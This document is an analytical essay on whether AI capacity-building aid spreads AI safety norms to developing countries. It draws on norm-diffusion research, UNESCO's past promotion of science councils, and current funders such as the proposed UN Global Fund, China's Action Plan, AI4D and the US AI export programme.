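# Capacity-Building Aid and the Spread of AI Safety Norms to Developing States

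## What is capacity-building aid, and how could it carry a norm?

Capacity-building aid is outside funding, advice, training or tools meant to make a state's people and institutions more capable. In AI, it includes courses for civil servants, consultants who help a ministry draft its national AI strategy, and free software for testing an AI system before an agency buys it. Governments, UN bodies, development banks and technology companies fund this work in developing countries.

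The public case for capacity-building aid is mostly about fairness. In *Objective 5.9*, a commitment to seek voluntary finance for AI capacity-building, the United Nations warns that without investment many countries will go without and global inequality will widen. The passage does not mention safety. But whoever writes the syllabus for an AI course decides which dangers it covers. This is called donor framing, the way a funder defines the problem and therefore which risks and remedies a programme covers. Through donor framing, help with AI can also spread expectations about how a state should handle it.

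### Aid, loans, trade and treaties

The UN uses "capacity" broadly. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists gaps in skills, institutions, infrastructure and financing. A narrower sense is more useful for studying how norms spread, because funders can pay for infrastructure without promoting any view on how to use it. A lender can finance a data centre, for example, without having an opinion on how officials should test a model.

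Trade can change a country's AI practice without any aid. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, treats imports and aid as separate channels and cites a count of 155 Chinese AI projects in 64 importing countries between 2000 and 2017. Trade rules add pressure too, because a firm that wants to sell an AI product in the European Union has to meet EU law, regardless of its home government's position. A treaty binds the states that have consented to it, and the other parties can complain if one of them breaks it, whereas a state that ignores a capacity-building workshop breaches no obligation.

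In practice these overlap. Development banks attach advisers to loans for projects such as cables, and much cybersecurity training has developed around the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. In these cases, only the advice and training are capacity-building aid.

### What counts as an AI safety norm

Scholars of international relations broadly agree on what a norm is. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Because a norm concerns how people ought to behave, they can expect disapproval for breaking it and praise for keeping it, or no reaction once keeping it has become habit. The people who promote a norm think by definition that it is good, but they can be wrong. Norms about racial superiority and imperialism were once widely accepted too.

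A norm concerns what actors ought to do, which nobody can observe directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look at how actors justify what they do. For example, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. Finnemore and Sikkink also insist on measuring norms separately from behaviour, because otherwise researchers could not test whether a norm had changed behaviour.

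An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how states and firms should identify, test, limit or report AI risks. By the land-mine test, a ministry has recognised the norm if it skips a pre-purchase check and writes a memo to excuse itself, but not if it skips the check because nobody there has heard of it.

AI safety overlaps with AI ethics and AI governance, and programmes often treat the three as one subject. If a state uses an AI system to score applicants for a benefit, an ethicist will ask whether it is fair to score people this way and what the state owes to those it turns down. A safety engineer will ask how often the system fails, whether someone can fool it, who can switch it off and who is told when it goes wrong. Bias testing belongs to both fields. Governance is the wider system of laws, offices and budgets that determines who has the authority to ask either kind of question.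 It also includes matters that have little to do with harm, such as attracting investment.

AI risks also differ in their time horizon. Proximate risks are near-term harms from AI already in use, such as disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud. Structural risks are longer-term dangers such as concentrated power, lost human oversight and advanced systems with harmful goals. The two overlap, because a surveillance network that a government buys this year may concentrate power for decades, but addressing them requires different expertise and institutions.

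Most programmes use neither term, referring instead to "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI, which can mean almost anything. When Muğurtay writes about responsible AI in developing countries, the concerns are exported surveillance systems, faked audio in election campaigns and dependence on foreign suppliers. An engineer at an AI company could use the same phrase for tests of whether a model will resist being shut down. A programme's label is therefore poor evidence of which norm, if any, it is spreading, and one has to look at its syllabus, questionnaire or software to find out.

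### Five routes

Political scientists call the spread of policies between countries "policy diffusion". Gilardi's review *Transnational diffusion* defines diffusion as a consequence of interdependence, meaning that what one government does depends partly on what others do, and sorts its mechanisms into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) uses nearly the same list, with "social construction" in place of emulation.

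None of these mechanisms needs a donor. Aid adds someone who wants the policy to spread and pays to spread it, so this section removes competition from the list and adds two channels that matter a good deal in aid, outside assessments and donated tools. Competition remains a rival explanation, since a government may pass an AI law because its neighbour did and investors seemed to like it.

The most direct way to spread a norm is through rewards or conditions. A funder makes money or standing conditional on a specific step, such as publishing an AI strategy or creating an oversight office. The government takes the step if it judges the reward worthwhile, and it need not believe in the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink note that organisations like the UN and the World Bank may have resources and leverage over the weak or developing states they hope to convert, whereas networks of campaigners dealing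 with powerful states usually have to persuade them. Where rewards or conditions drive adoption, one would expect a clause in the grant agreement, adoption shortly before a payment falls due, a preference for cheap and visible measures, and a loss of interest when the funding ends.

Teaching can spread a norm by changing what officials think the problem is. Outsiders define a problem and a proper response to it, then bring officials to a course or conference or send an adviser to work in the ministry. The officials come away with a vocabulary and a policy template, and some of them argue for the template at home. In the diffusion literature, "learning" means that a government studies results elsewhere and updates its views, whereas officials who are taught may simply take the teacher's word. Staffing also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Peter Haas's research on the cleanup of the Mediterranean,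 in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and fill them with like-minded ecologists. If teaching spread the norm, later drafts should contain the course's phrases, former trainees should sit on the drafting committees, and the policy should outlast the grant.

Assessments and rankings exert influence through their choice of categories. A readiness assessment is a structured review of a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure for AI, usually ending in recommendations. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, runs a well-known one. The assessor chooses the headings, officials gather answers under them, and the report identifies gaps. The gaps become a to-do list, with some extra urgency if a neighbouring country has scored better. E-International Relations' *Teaching International Organizations as Bureaucracies* reproduces a 1999 passage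 in which Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore wrote that bureaucracies routinely classify information and that "this classification process is bound up with power". Their claim is about where power lies and leaves open how often governments act on the result. A national plan with the same headings and omissions as the assessment would be evidence of its influence.

A government may also copy its peers. Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a norm. First campaigners win over a few states (emergence), then other states imitate those leaders (cascade), and finally people internalise the norm and stop arguing about it. They say the tipping point between emergence and cascade rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Many norms never reach it. Their main case is women's suffrage, which twenty states adopted between 1848 and 1930, all under strong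 pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, and by then countries were adopting it without domestic pressure.

Aid can speed up imitation by paying for regional meetings, study tours and model laws. It can also turn a recipient into an example for others. ITU reports that Costa Rica has developed an OECD AI toolkit to share with Central American and Caribbean neighbours. When countries imitate each other, adoptions cluster within a region or language group, and the texts share passages. However, the same pattern would appear if one consultant drafted the strategies of three neighbouring countries.

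The last route is through defaults built into tools. A donor supplies software, a model or a dataset whose makers have already decided what it records, what it refuses to do, which tests it runs and who may override it. Officials use the tool as supplied, and its settings eventually become the office's normal practice. Many such tools are digital public goods, meaning openly licensed software, data, models or content that meets a published standard and serves development goals. Muğurtay points out that most large language models reflect their creators' social and political attitudes, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek, which either declines questions about Tiananmen Square or answers along official lines. Defaults should produce practices that have no policy behind them. Staff follow the procedure but cannot cite a rule for it, and they change it when the supplier issues an update. By Finnemore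 and Sikkink's definition, such a practice is not a norm until colleagues object when somebody turns the setting off.

A single UN programme may train officials, score their country and pay for the regional conference, so the traces will often overlap. Past research gives some guidance on where to look first. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons summarized a volume of diffusion studies, largely on economic policy, and found strong support for competition and emulation. They doubted that textbook rational learning is common, because it requires more information and better inference than governments can manage.

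### How UNESCO taught states to have a science policy

Some of the best evidence that international organizations teach norms to states comes from the decades after the Second World War, when governments across the world set up central bodies to coordinate national science. *International organizations as teachers of norms* (Finnemore, 1993) examines why they did so. The usual explanation would be that a state builds such a body when it needs one, because it has acquired many scientists, a large research budget or a dangerous neighbour and now has science to coordinate.

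She first tested that answer by comparing the pattern of adoption with indicators of need, including the number of scientists in research jobs, research spending as a share of GDP, income per head and military spending. The indicators did not correlate with adoption, and some states created these bodies with little apparent need for them. The Congo set up its national council for scientific research in 1963, when it reported nine working research scientists, spent 0.11 percent of GDP on research and had a GDP per head of $253. Cameroon did the same in 1965 with eighty scientists and research spending of 0.16 percent of GDP. Both spent only a little over 2 percent of national product on defence.

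Finnemore then went to UNESCO's archives in Paris to find out what else had happened. In the early 1950s UNESCO surveyed its members' existing national research councils and held a meeting about them. Its General Conference passed resolutions in 1960 and 1964, and it later set up a special unit for research organisation and held a series of regional conferences. At the time of the Latin American conference, only Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had a science policy body. UNESCO also sent missions to help governments found such bodies. Finnemore lists missions as complete or under way in fifteen countries, including Algeria, Iran, Kenya, Senegal and Venezuela.

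UNESCO's work in Lebanon illustrates the method. In 1961 Yvan de Hemptinne, a UNESCO official, proposed an elaborate three-tier structure for coordinating Lebanese science, which his superiors, including the Director-General, made him simplify. Lebanon's National Scientific Commission wrote a draft law in November, UNESCO commented on it, and by February 1962 there was a third text that merged the Lebanese draft with de Hemptinne's. De Hemptinne's version would have guaranteed the new council at least 1 percent of the state budget. UNESCO consultants were still writing reports on Lebanese science policy in 1968. The Director-General had said early on that he valued the project as an example for others, which suggests that he was relying partly on imitation to spread the model.

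Even where governments drafted their own laws, nearly all the drafts cited a UNESCO regional conference, such as the 1964 Lagos conference for African states, as the prompt. We would expect such citations if the governments had learned from UNESCO.

Finnemore herself points out that relying on UNESCO's archive in Paris risks overrating UNESCO's role. Files from a range of national capitals would have been better, but she could not get access to them. In addition, a number of the countries on the mission list had only just become independent and were building whole governments at once. They might have created many of the same councils without much teaching, out of a general wish to have what other states had. The finding about need holds either way, but it is less certain how much of the credit belongs to UNESCO and how much to imitation.

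An organisation can also teach a norm without knowing the subject in advance. *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* traces how UNESCO later moved first to set international standards for bioethics, although it had no relevant expertise and the topic was closer to other organisations' mandates. Enterprising officials brought in outside experts and worked through them.

### What happens on arrival

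Finnemore was explaining why the councils existed, which is a separate question from whether they went on to coordinate any science. Research on what happens to imported norms points to two quite different outcomes.

Norm localisation is the reworking of an imported norm by local actors so that it fits existing beliefs and practice. Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, took the idea from historians of Southeast Asia, who had argued that the region's early rulers sought out Indian ideas about kingship to raise their own standing, kept what suited them and dropped the rest. Older beliefs survived, often with more prestige than before. Acharya objects to portraying norm diffusion as active outsiders teaching passive pupils, and names Finnemore's UNESCO study among the works that encourage this view.

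For modern evidence, he compares two proposals that reached ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in the 1990s. One was "common security", an idea from Cold War Europe that was recast for the region as "cooperative security". ASEAN adopted it, began formal security dialogues among its members and took a central role in a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. The other proposal drew on humanitarian intervention. Even when softened into "flexible engagement", it conflicted with the rule that members stay out of one another's internal affairs, and it produced only some weak policy instruments.

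Acharya derives from this the conditions under which localisation is likely. Some parts of the existing order must still be strong, while others seem inadequate for a new problem. The norm needs credible local advocates whom nobody sees as stooges of outside forces. It must also be possible to graft the foreign norm onto local practice, and local institutions should be able to gain recognition by associating with it. Acharya takes localisation to have happened when an institution adopts new tasks or members, along with new instruments, while keeping its original goals.

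On these terms, an AI safety norm has a fair chance where it can be attached to something a state already values, such as an audit office or a duty on officials to give reasons for their decisions. The risk is that pruning removes too much. Acharya requires that the norm keep its core attributes, but a ministry might well keep the pages on fraud and drop those on human control of advanced systems. Adopting a norm's language is not enough to localise it either. Capie argues that Southeast Asian states never localised the Responsibility to Protect, the doctrine that outsiders may have to act when a state fails to shield its people from atrocities. Some governments in the region spoke of "sovereignty as responsibility", but there were few signs that local actors were driving the idea.

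The other possible outcome is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of a working institution without acquiring its function. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) uses the term to explain why heavy spending on administrative reform can produce little administrative ability. It argues that donors reward organisations for adopting "modern" or "best practice" forms. Organisations that cannot easily improve their performance can nearly always improve their appearance, so they do that instead. They still receive the reward and the pressure to perform goes away, which leaves them in what the paper calls a capability trap. Donors make matters worse when they then give the new body tasks far beyond its ability, which the paper calls "premature load bearing".

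Hardly anyone in the aid business defends copying standard solutions from one country to another. Nearly all would say they favour country ownership, meaning the recipient state's control over a programme's aims, design and follow-up. Pritchett and colleagues think the habit persists because large agencies are organised to spread standard solutions, whatever their staff believe. They accept some copying, since a vaccine works much the same way everywhere and there are few tools against hyperinflation. Copying goes wrong in work like teaching or health care, which depends on huge numbers of people using their judgement face to face. AI safety includes both sorts of task. A standard set of tests for a model may transfer fairly well, but deciding to halt a system that a powerful minister wants takes judgement and nerve, which a toolkit can't supply.

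Uganda is a standard example of mimicry. In *Overcoming the limits of institutional reform in Uganda*, Andrews and Bategeka (2013) credit the country with three decades of steady reform and with laws, processes and structures that rank among the best in Africa. But they also found that officials often failed to implement the laws and carried out the processes poorly, in fields from procurement to anti-corruption.

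*Varieties of state-building in Africa* (Yanguas, 2017), however, compares Ghana, Rwanda and Uganda and argues against blanket claims of mimicry. Uganda did use highly visible reforms to secure donor funding, as long as they did not threaten the ruling coalition. In Rwanda, the regime fostered and protected a range of public sector reforms because it wanted them for its own legitimacy at home. Yanguas attributes the differences to the policy field, how far ahead the elite is looking, and how well the reform fits the elite's ideas. A finding of mimicry therefore needs evidence about the particular country and reform.

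How closely a recipient's AI policy resembles the donor's is often a poor measure of its success. A state that only mimics the donor can pass a law that looks perfect but has little effect, while a law adapted to local conditions may change what officials do even if its foreign sponsors find it odd or incomplete.

### A scale of adoption

A better measure is how far the norm has got inside the state. Four steps are enough to tell most cases apart:

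1. Words in a document. A strategy, speech or set of principles contains the norm. This costs almost nothing.
2. A law or institution. Parliament passes an act, or the government founds an office with a mandate to test AI systems or to collect reports of failures.
3. A budget and staff. The office has money from one year to the next, preferably from the state's own funds, and people who know how to do the work.
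4. Changed conduct. An agency delays, alters or cancels a system because of a test result, or a ministry reports a failure that it could have hidden.

The Congo's research council reached the second step in 1963, but with nine scientists it was probably weak at the third. De Hemptinne tried to write the third step into the second with the 1 percent clause. Andrews and Bategeka's evidence suggests that Uganda's reforms often stall before the fourth step.

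States do not have to take the steps in order. A donated tool can change conduct in an office that has no policy, and a grant condition can lead a state through the first three steps in a single year. The scale measures adoption rather than conviction, since a government may run every test a donor asks for and stop when the funding ends. Evidence of conviction would be officials continuing to run the test after it has become inconvenient and nobody is paying for it.

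## Who pays for AI capacity-building, and what do they want it to achieve?

Most published figures for AI capacity-building are pledges, and some of the largest have no identified money behind them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in a July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, that several recent announcements gave no clear source of funds. The largest pledge to developing countries in the report was a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, which a summit in Kigali had resolved to create that April. The report also included €200 billion of European Union investment, most of it for Europe's own AI industry. Even if the Africa fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

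Funders also disagree about the main danger. The table's money column mixes targets, pledges and ongoing programmes because figures for actual spending are scarce.

| Funder | Money | Stated purpose | Dangers it stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | $3 billion target for a Global Fund that does not yet exist | A minimum of AI capacity in the poorest states | Exclusion from AI, harm to human rights |
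| China | Training places, centres and services, with no overall sum | Development and an equal voice for the global South | Loss of human control, exclusion by richer states |
| UK and Canada (AI4D) | £80 million, pledged with partners in 2023 | African research, language tools and regulation | Unfair or unsafe use |
| Germany | Mainly advice and training | Officials who can govern AI | Harm from systems that governments buy or license |
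| United States | Export finance, after deep aid cuts | Sales of American AI | Security breaches, dependence on rivals |
| Companies and foundations | From $7.5 million to billions per pledge | Public datasets and tools, or new markets | Varies widely |

### The UN's resolution and financing plan

In July 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 78/311, which calls for more international cooperation on AI capacity-building. China drafted it and the United States supported it. China's foreign minister put the number of co-sponsors at 143 in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024). The resolution covers only civilian AI. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it is a recommendation, so it does not require any government to provide funding.

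That September, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a global fund. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, counted 118 countries, mainly in the global South, that were party to none of the AI governance efforts it had sampled, while seven were party to all of them. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to give every region a minimum of AI capacity and to promote "common templates for interoperable governance". The fund was therefore meant to spread norms from the start, although not safety norms in particular.

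Guterres turned the proposal into a set of options in the July 2025 report (A/79/966). The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). A tier 0 country typically has unreliable electricity and internet access, very few trained people and no AI strategy. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy. The Fund would concentrate on tier 0 and parts of tier 1, where private investors see too little return. Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up one tier in two to four years. Each country would get a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, plus a national strategy and a part in international cooperation.

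Governments and foundations would supply most of the money, but Guterres also suggested less common sources. A group of large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of those transactions. Guterres cited as a precedent the airline ticket charge that funds Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the Fund would need more than seven years to reach even the bottom of its range. The platforms' donations would also be voluntary, unlike the ticket charge, which is a levy.

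Two other options rely on borrowing. Investors could buy AI development bonds, which donor governments would repay over ten or twenty years, as they do for the vaccine alliance Gavi. Or a creditor could cancel part of a country's debt if the country spends an equivalent amount on AI. Development banks could lend alongside the Fund in either case.

Guterres also proposed paying out some grants only when a country meets agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. This would let the AI fund spread norms through rewards and conditions, so the choice of targets matters. For debt swaps, the suggested milestones are a minimum level of computing infrastructure, a set number of trained professionals and a national strategy by a deadline. A government could meet all of these without testing any AI systems. The strategy milestone also encourages isomorphic mimicry,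 since a consultant can write a presentable strategy in a few months.

A/79/966 addresses safety, but mostly as a secondary concern. The minimum capacity is supposed to allow "safe experimentation" and to equip officials to write rules based on risk and human rights. Legal frameworks on discrimination, privacy and security appear in the move from tier 2 to tier 3. This order is questionable, because a tier 0 government can buy a facial recognition system from abroad this year, long before it has its own data centre.

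### Where the Global Fund stands

The Fund was still a proposal in late November 2026. The United Nations' public tracker has no milestone for creating a fund. The only milestone it lists for AI financing is the submission of the options report, which is marked complete.

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General Guterres again asked for money for the Fund. He set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, urged governments to establish the "proposed" Fund to finance infrastructure, in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that later that month Guterres promised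 to present recommendations for the Fund soon. The Fund was still a proposal at the AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, when allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) described it as one that Guterres "has proposed". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

The stated purpose has shifted somewhat towards safety. In New Delhi, Guterres said countries needed skills, data, affordable computing power and inclusive ecosystems. In Barbados, the Secretary-General called for shared safety measures and common approaches to testing, and for support so that every country can apply them. He said the summit could help countries check whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. A new brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI gives a practical reason for the shift. According to allAfrica,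 the panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A developer in California is unlikely to find those failures without help from people who speak the languages.

The summit's closing document urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and stronger institutions for managing AI risks.

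### A network of national centres

The UN has had more success with a cheaper project, a UN-supported network of centres that would teach, advise and share resources. A/79/966 invited governments to create or nominate these centres. Saudi Arabia and Kenya had already been working on the idea, and the Saudi newspaper Okaz credits the network to them and to a UNESCO-sponsored AI ethics centre in Riyadh.

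By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). They included Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and Vietnam, and Slovakia was the only European Union member. The centres fill in an "offer sheet" listing the services they can provide to others. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed the cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). Guterres said soon afterwards that more than 20 countries had nominated centres.

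The network has no large budget to distribute, and its members supply their own staff and courses. This weakens any one donor's control over the content, but it also means that centres teach safety only if they choose to. At least one, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai that helped to coordinate the network's creation, has run training modules on AI ethics and security governance for officials and researchers from the global South. A Chinese university is therefore already providing governance training under a UN label.

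### China's Action Plan and a new organisation

China announced its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a UN meeting in September 2024, which it hosted with Zambia. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended. The plan has five aims:

1. Connect countries' AI and digital infrastructure.
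2. Apply AI in industry, under the slogan "AI Plus".
3. Raise AI literacy and train people.
4. Improve the security and diversity of data.
5. Keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

China set out ten actions to serve these aims. The ones Wang described include joint research on models, an international cooperation platform, open-source communities, language resources and ten workshops by the end of 2025. Under the fifth aim, China offers to coordinate AI strategies with other governments and to share policies and technical practices in "testing, evaluation, certification and regulation". Wang also proposed a "group of friends", a loose club of UN members, to support the work.

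On paper, that fifth aim is a more direct offer of safety assistance than anything in the UN's financing plan. Certification in particular tends to stay in place once an agency adopts it, because suppliers adjust to it. A state that copied Chinese certification would also copy Chinese ideas about what a safe system may say, which for language models cover political content. Wang did not say which tests China would share.

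China's language on risk covers structural risks as well as proximate ones. Wang said that AI must always remain under human control and that people must be able to monitor and trace it. President Xi Jinping also called for human control in Shanghai in July 2026. But *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is almost certainly a criticism of American limits on chip exports. China therefore teaches both that AI needs human control and that other states should not use safety or security as a reason to withhold it. Many developing countries will find the second message at least as attractive as the first.

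Xi's new offers in Shanghai came without a total price. They included 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings such as ASEAN and the African Union, and help for 30 countries in using a Chinese weather-warning system, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). The weather system may do a lot of good, but it has little to do with governing AI. The same day, China released an action plan on AI ethics that calls for cooperation on risk management and governance capacity-building, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

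The most lasting result may be the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries signed an agreement to create on 16 July 2026, with headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" through cooperation and global governance. Guterres attended the signing. WAICO is too new to judge by results, but it gives China a permanent place from which to run programmes, including any it might otherwise have run through the UN.

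### Britain, Canada, Germany and the European Union

Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) is the clearest example of a Western programme with governance among its goals. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Swedish aid agency started it in Africa in 2020 with 20 million Canadian dollars. At the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government announced an £80 million expansion with Canada, the Gates Foundation, the United States and African partners.

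The British announcement is more useful than most because it set targets. The partners aimed to create or expand at least eight "responsible AI" research labs at African universities, help at least ten countries write sound regulation for "responsible, equitable and safe AI", make AI work in 46 African languages, and lower barriers for African firms. The projects AI4D supports include the African Hub on AI Safety at the University of Cape Town. The £80 million is a pledge by several funders over several years, so it is a poor guide to annual spending. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, so every programme in that budget now faces more competition for money.

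Germany contributes largely through advice and training. Its aid agency GIZ runs advisory work, including the FAIR Forward programme, and a five-module course in AI governance for policymakers. In A/79/966 the United Nations uses the course as a case study of non-financial support. Participants work on rules for supervised trials of new systems, tools for assessing an algorithm's likely impact, and guidelines for public purchasing. This is AI safety in a fairly concrete sense, aimed at immediate risks. A welfare ministry can learn from an impact assessment that a scoring system treats rural applicants badly. It would learn much less from an assessment of a general-purpose agent whose abilities even the developer does not fully understand.

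The European Union's spending on AI capacity-building is harder to estimate. Its overseas investment plan, Global Gateway, set out to mobilise up to €300 billion between 2021 and 2027, but that total covers energy, transport, health and education as well as digital projects. The EU promotes "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI, by which it means AI that respects fundamental rights. Because foreign firms and governments want access to its market, the EU needs aid less than other funders do to spread that norm.

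### The United States after the aid cuts

The United States used to promote AI risk management through aid. In September 2024, the aid agency USAID and the State Department published a guide to AI in global development that drew on the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. That month, the State Department and eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, also promised more than $100 million for AI work in developing countries.

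Little of the aid system behind these efforts survived 2025. President Donald Trump froze foreign aid when he returned to office in January. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 percent of USAID's programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what was left.

Three weeks later Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI. The order created a programme in which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. Chosen packages can get federal loans, guarantees and technical assistance. The order's stated purpose is to extend American leadership and reduce the world's dependence on AI from adversaries. An agency in a developing country may well gain skills from such a package, but it would gain them as a customer.

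The order retains some safety content by requiring each package to include measures for the security and cybersecurity of AI models, which should make them harder to steal or tamper with. It does not require the seller to help the buyer build an office that can test or refuse a system. American products also come with their developers' default safeguards, such as limits on dangerous requests, so the export programme can still spread some safety practice. The companies choose these safeguards, and foreign governments have little say in them.

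The administration's position on international rules makes a return to norm-building aid unlikely for now. In September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same article describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Washington is evidently willing to discuss safety with its main rival, but its offer to most developing countries is commercial.

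### Companies and foundations

Private money is hard to classify because companies use the language of development for ordinary investment. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists development funding and ordinary investment side by side. The Gates Foundation and Rwanda announced $7.5 million for a hub that applies AI to health, farming and education, and Google promised $37 million for AI across Africa. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that began at the Paris summit in 2025, started with $400 million for public datasets and open-source tools.

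Microsoft's commitments are far larger, at $300 million in South Africa, $1.3 billion in Mexico and $1.7 billion in Indonesia. The white paper also lists $14.7 billion for Brazil, but Microsoft announced 14.7 billion Brazilian reais, then worth about $2.7 billion. Much of this money is business investment, since it buys cloud and data-centre capacity that Microsoft will own and rent out.

The UN has proposed a matching scheme for in-kind help in which firms would offer computing credits or courses at cost, or below the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Recipients would have to request the help, and it would have to fit their national strategies and "shared normative commitments". These safeguards are worth having, but a firm that trains a country's officials on its own products also shapes what they regard as normal. The firm has an obvious interest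 in teaching them to use AI well, but less interest in teaching them when to cancel its contract.

At the Barbados summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", and also that its spread in the global South needed to speed up.

### The Oxford proposal for a voting cap

A funder that supplies most of a programme's money can usually decide what the programme is for. Velasco and colleagues call this capture and treat it as one of two common ways global funds fail. The other is volatility, where a fund with few donors loses much of its income when one of them changes its mind. The American cuts of 2025 illustrate this second problem.

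Their main remedy for capture is to cap each contributor at 20 percent of the voting rights. Independent experts would review proposals, and recipient governments would write their own investment cases with budgets and indicators. An approved country would usually get a first year of funding, then more if a review went well. To deal with volatility, they recommend that donors refill the fund every three to five years and that the fund hold a year of planned spending in reserve.

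The proposal rests on a comparison of nine existing funds, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund. The researchers chose funds that differed widely and looked for features that recurred in the more effective ones. They describe the results as hypotheses and note that no published research systematically examines which ways of financing AI capacity are effective in poor countries.

Capping each donor at a fifth of the votes would stop any one donor from dictating terms. It would improve on the UN's plan, which puts donors, UN bodies and beneficiaries on a steering committee but specifies no limit on votes. However, three donors with similar views could still hold 60 percent of the votes, and a government willing to pay for half the fund may reject the cap and spend the money through its own agency instead. Donors also do much of their framing before any vote, when somebody drafts the application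 form or pays the consultant who writes the investment case. The rule that countries prepare their own investment cases therefore probably does more for country ownership than the cap, if they have the staff to do it.

The white paper's financing framework covers data, algorithms and computing power. It leaves out talent and governance, although the paper calls both essential. A fund on this model could distribute votes fairly and still spend very little on safety.

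### How much goes to safety and governance?

No funder's published figures properly show what share of capacity-building money goes to AI safety and governance, but the pledges allow a rough estimate. AI4D, Current AI, the 2024 American partnership and the Google and Gates commitments total about $645 million. Of these, only AI4D has safe regulation among its headline targets. If all of its roughly $100 million counted as safety and governance, the share would be about 15 percent. Adding Microsoft's four national investments to the total lowers the share to about 1.5 percent.

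Both figures could be too high or too low. AI4D also pays for language tools and support for firms, so counting all of it overstates governance funding. But Current AI or the American partnership may fund some governance work, and the total omits China, Germany and the UN agencies, which all offer some governance training without a comparable budget line. Not all of the money is for poor countries. Even so, only a large uncounted governance budget would change the finding that most of the money is for access, skills and adoption. Funding for safety in the narrower sense, such as testing systems or reporting failures, must be smaller than governance funding.

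A small share of the money can still buy substantial influence, because advice is much cheaper than computing power. One adviser with a good template can affect a national AI strategy more than a data centre does. UNESCO's campaign for science councils cost a tiny fraction of what the science itself would have cost.

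## How do outside assessments and advisers shape AI strategies?

UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology that more than 70 countries were going through its AI readiness assessment by November 2025. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a non-binding set of principles based on human rights. The Recommendation committed UNESCO to assessing how ready each state was to carry it out, which led to the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023). Because the assessment measures readiness to apply principles that UNESCO itself promotes, it would identify many gaps in a country with excellent engineers but no interest in AI ethics.

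### How UNESCO assesses a country

UNESCO's field offices run the process and can adapt it to the country and the budget. The standard plan goes roughly like this:

1. UNESCO chooses a country after consulting its field offices, or the government asks for an assessment.
2. UNESCO secures the backing of senior politicians and forms a national team, ideally with people from several ministries, universities, civil society, business and UNESCO itself.
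3. At a launch event, politicians declare their support and UNESCO trains the team in the Recommendation.
4. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the answers to a long questionnaire. UNESCO fills in some of the figures beforehand from public databases, and the team can correct them.
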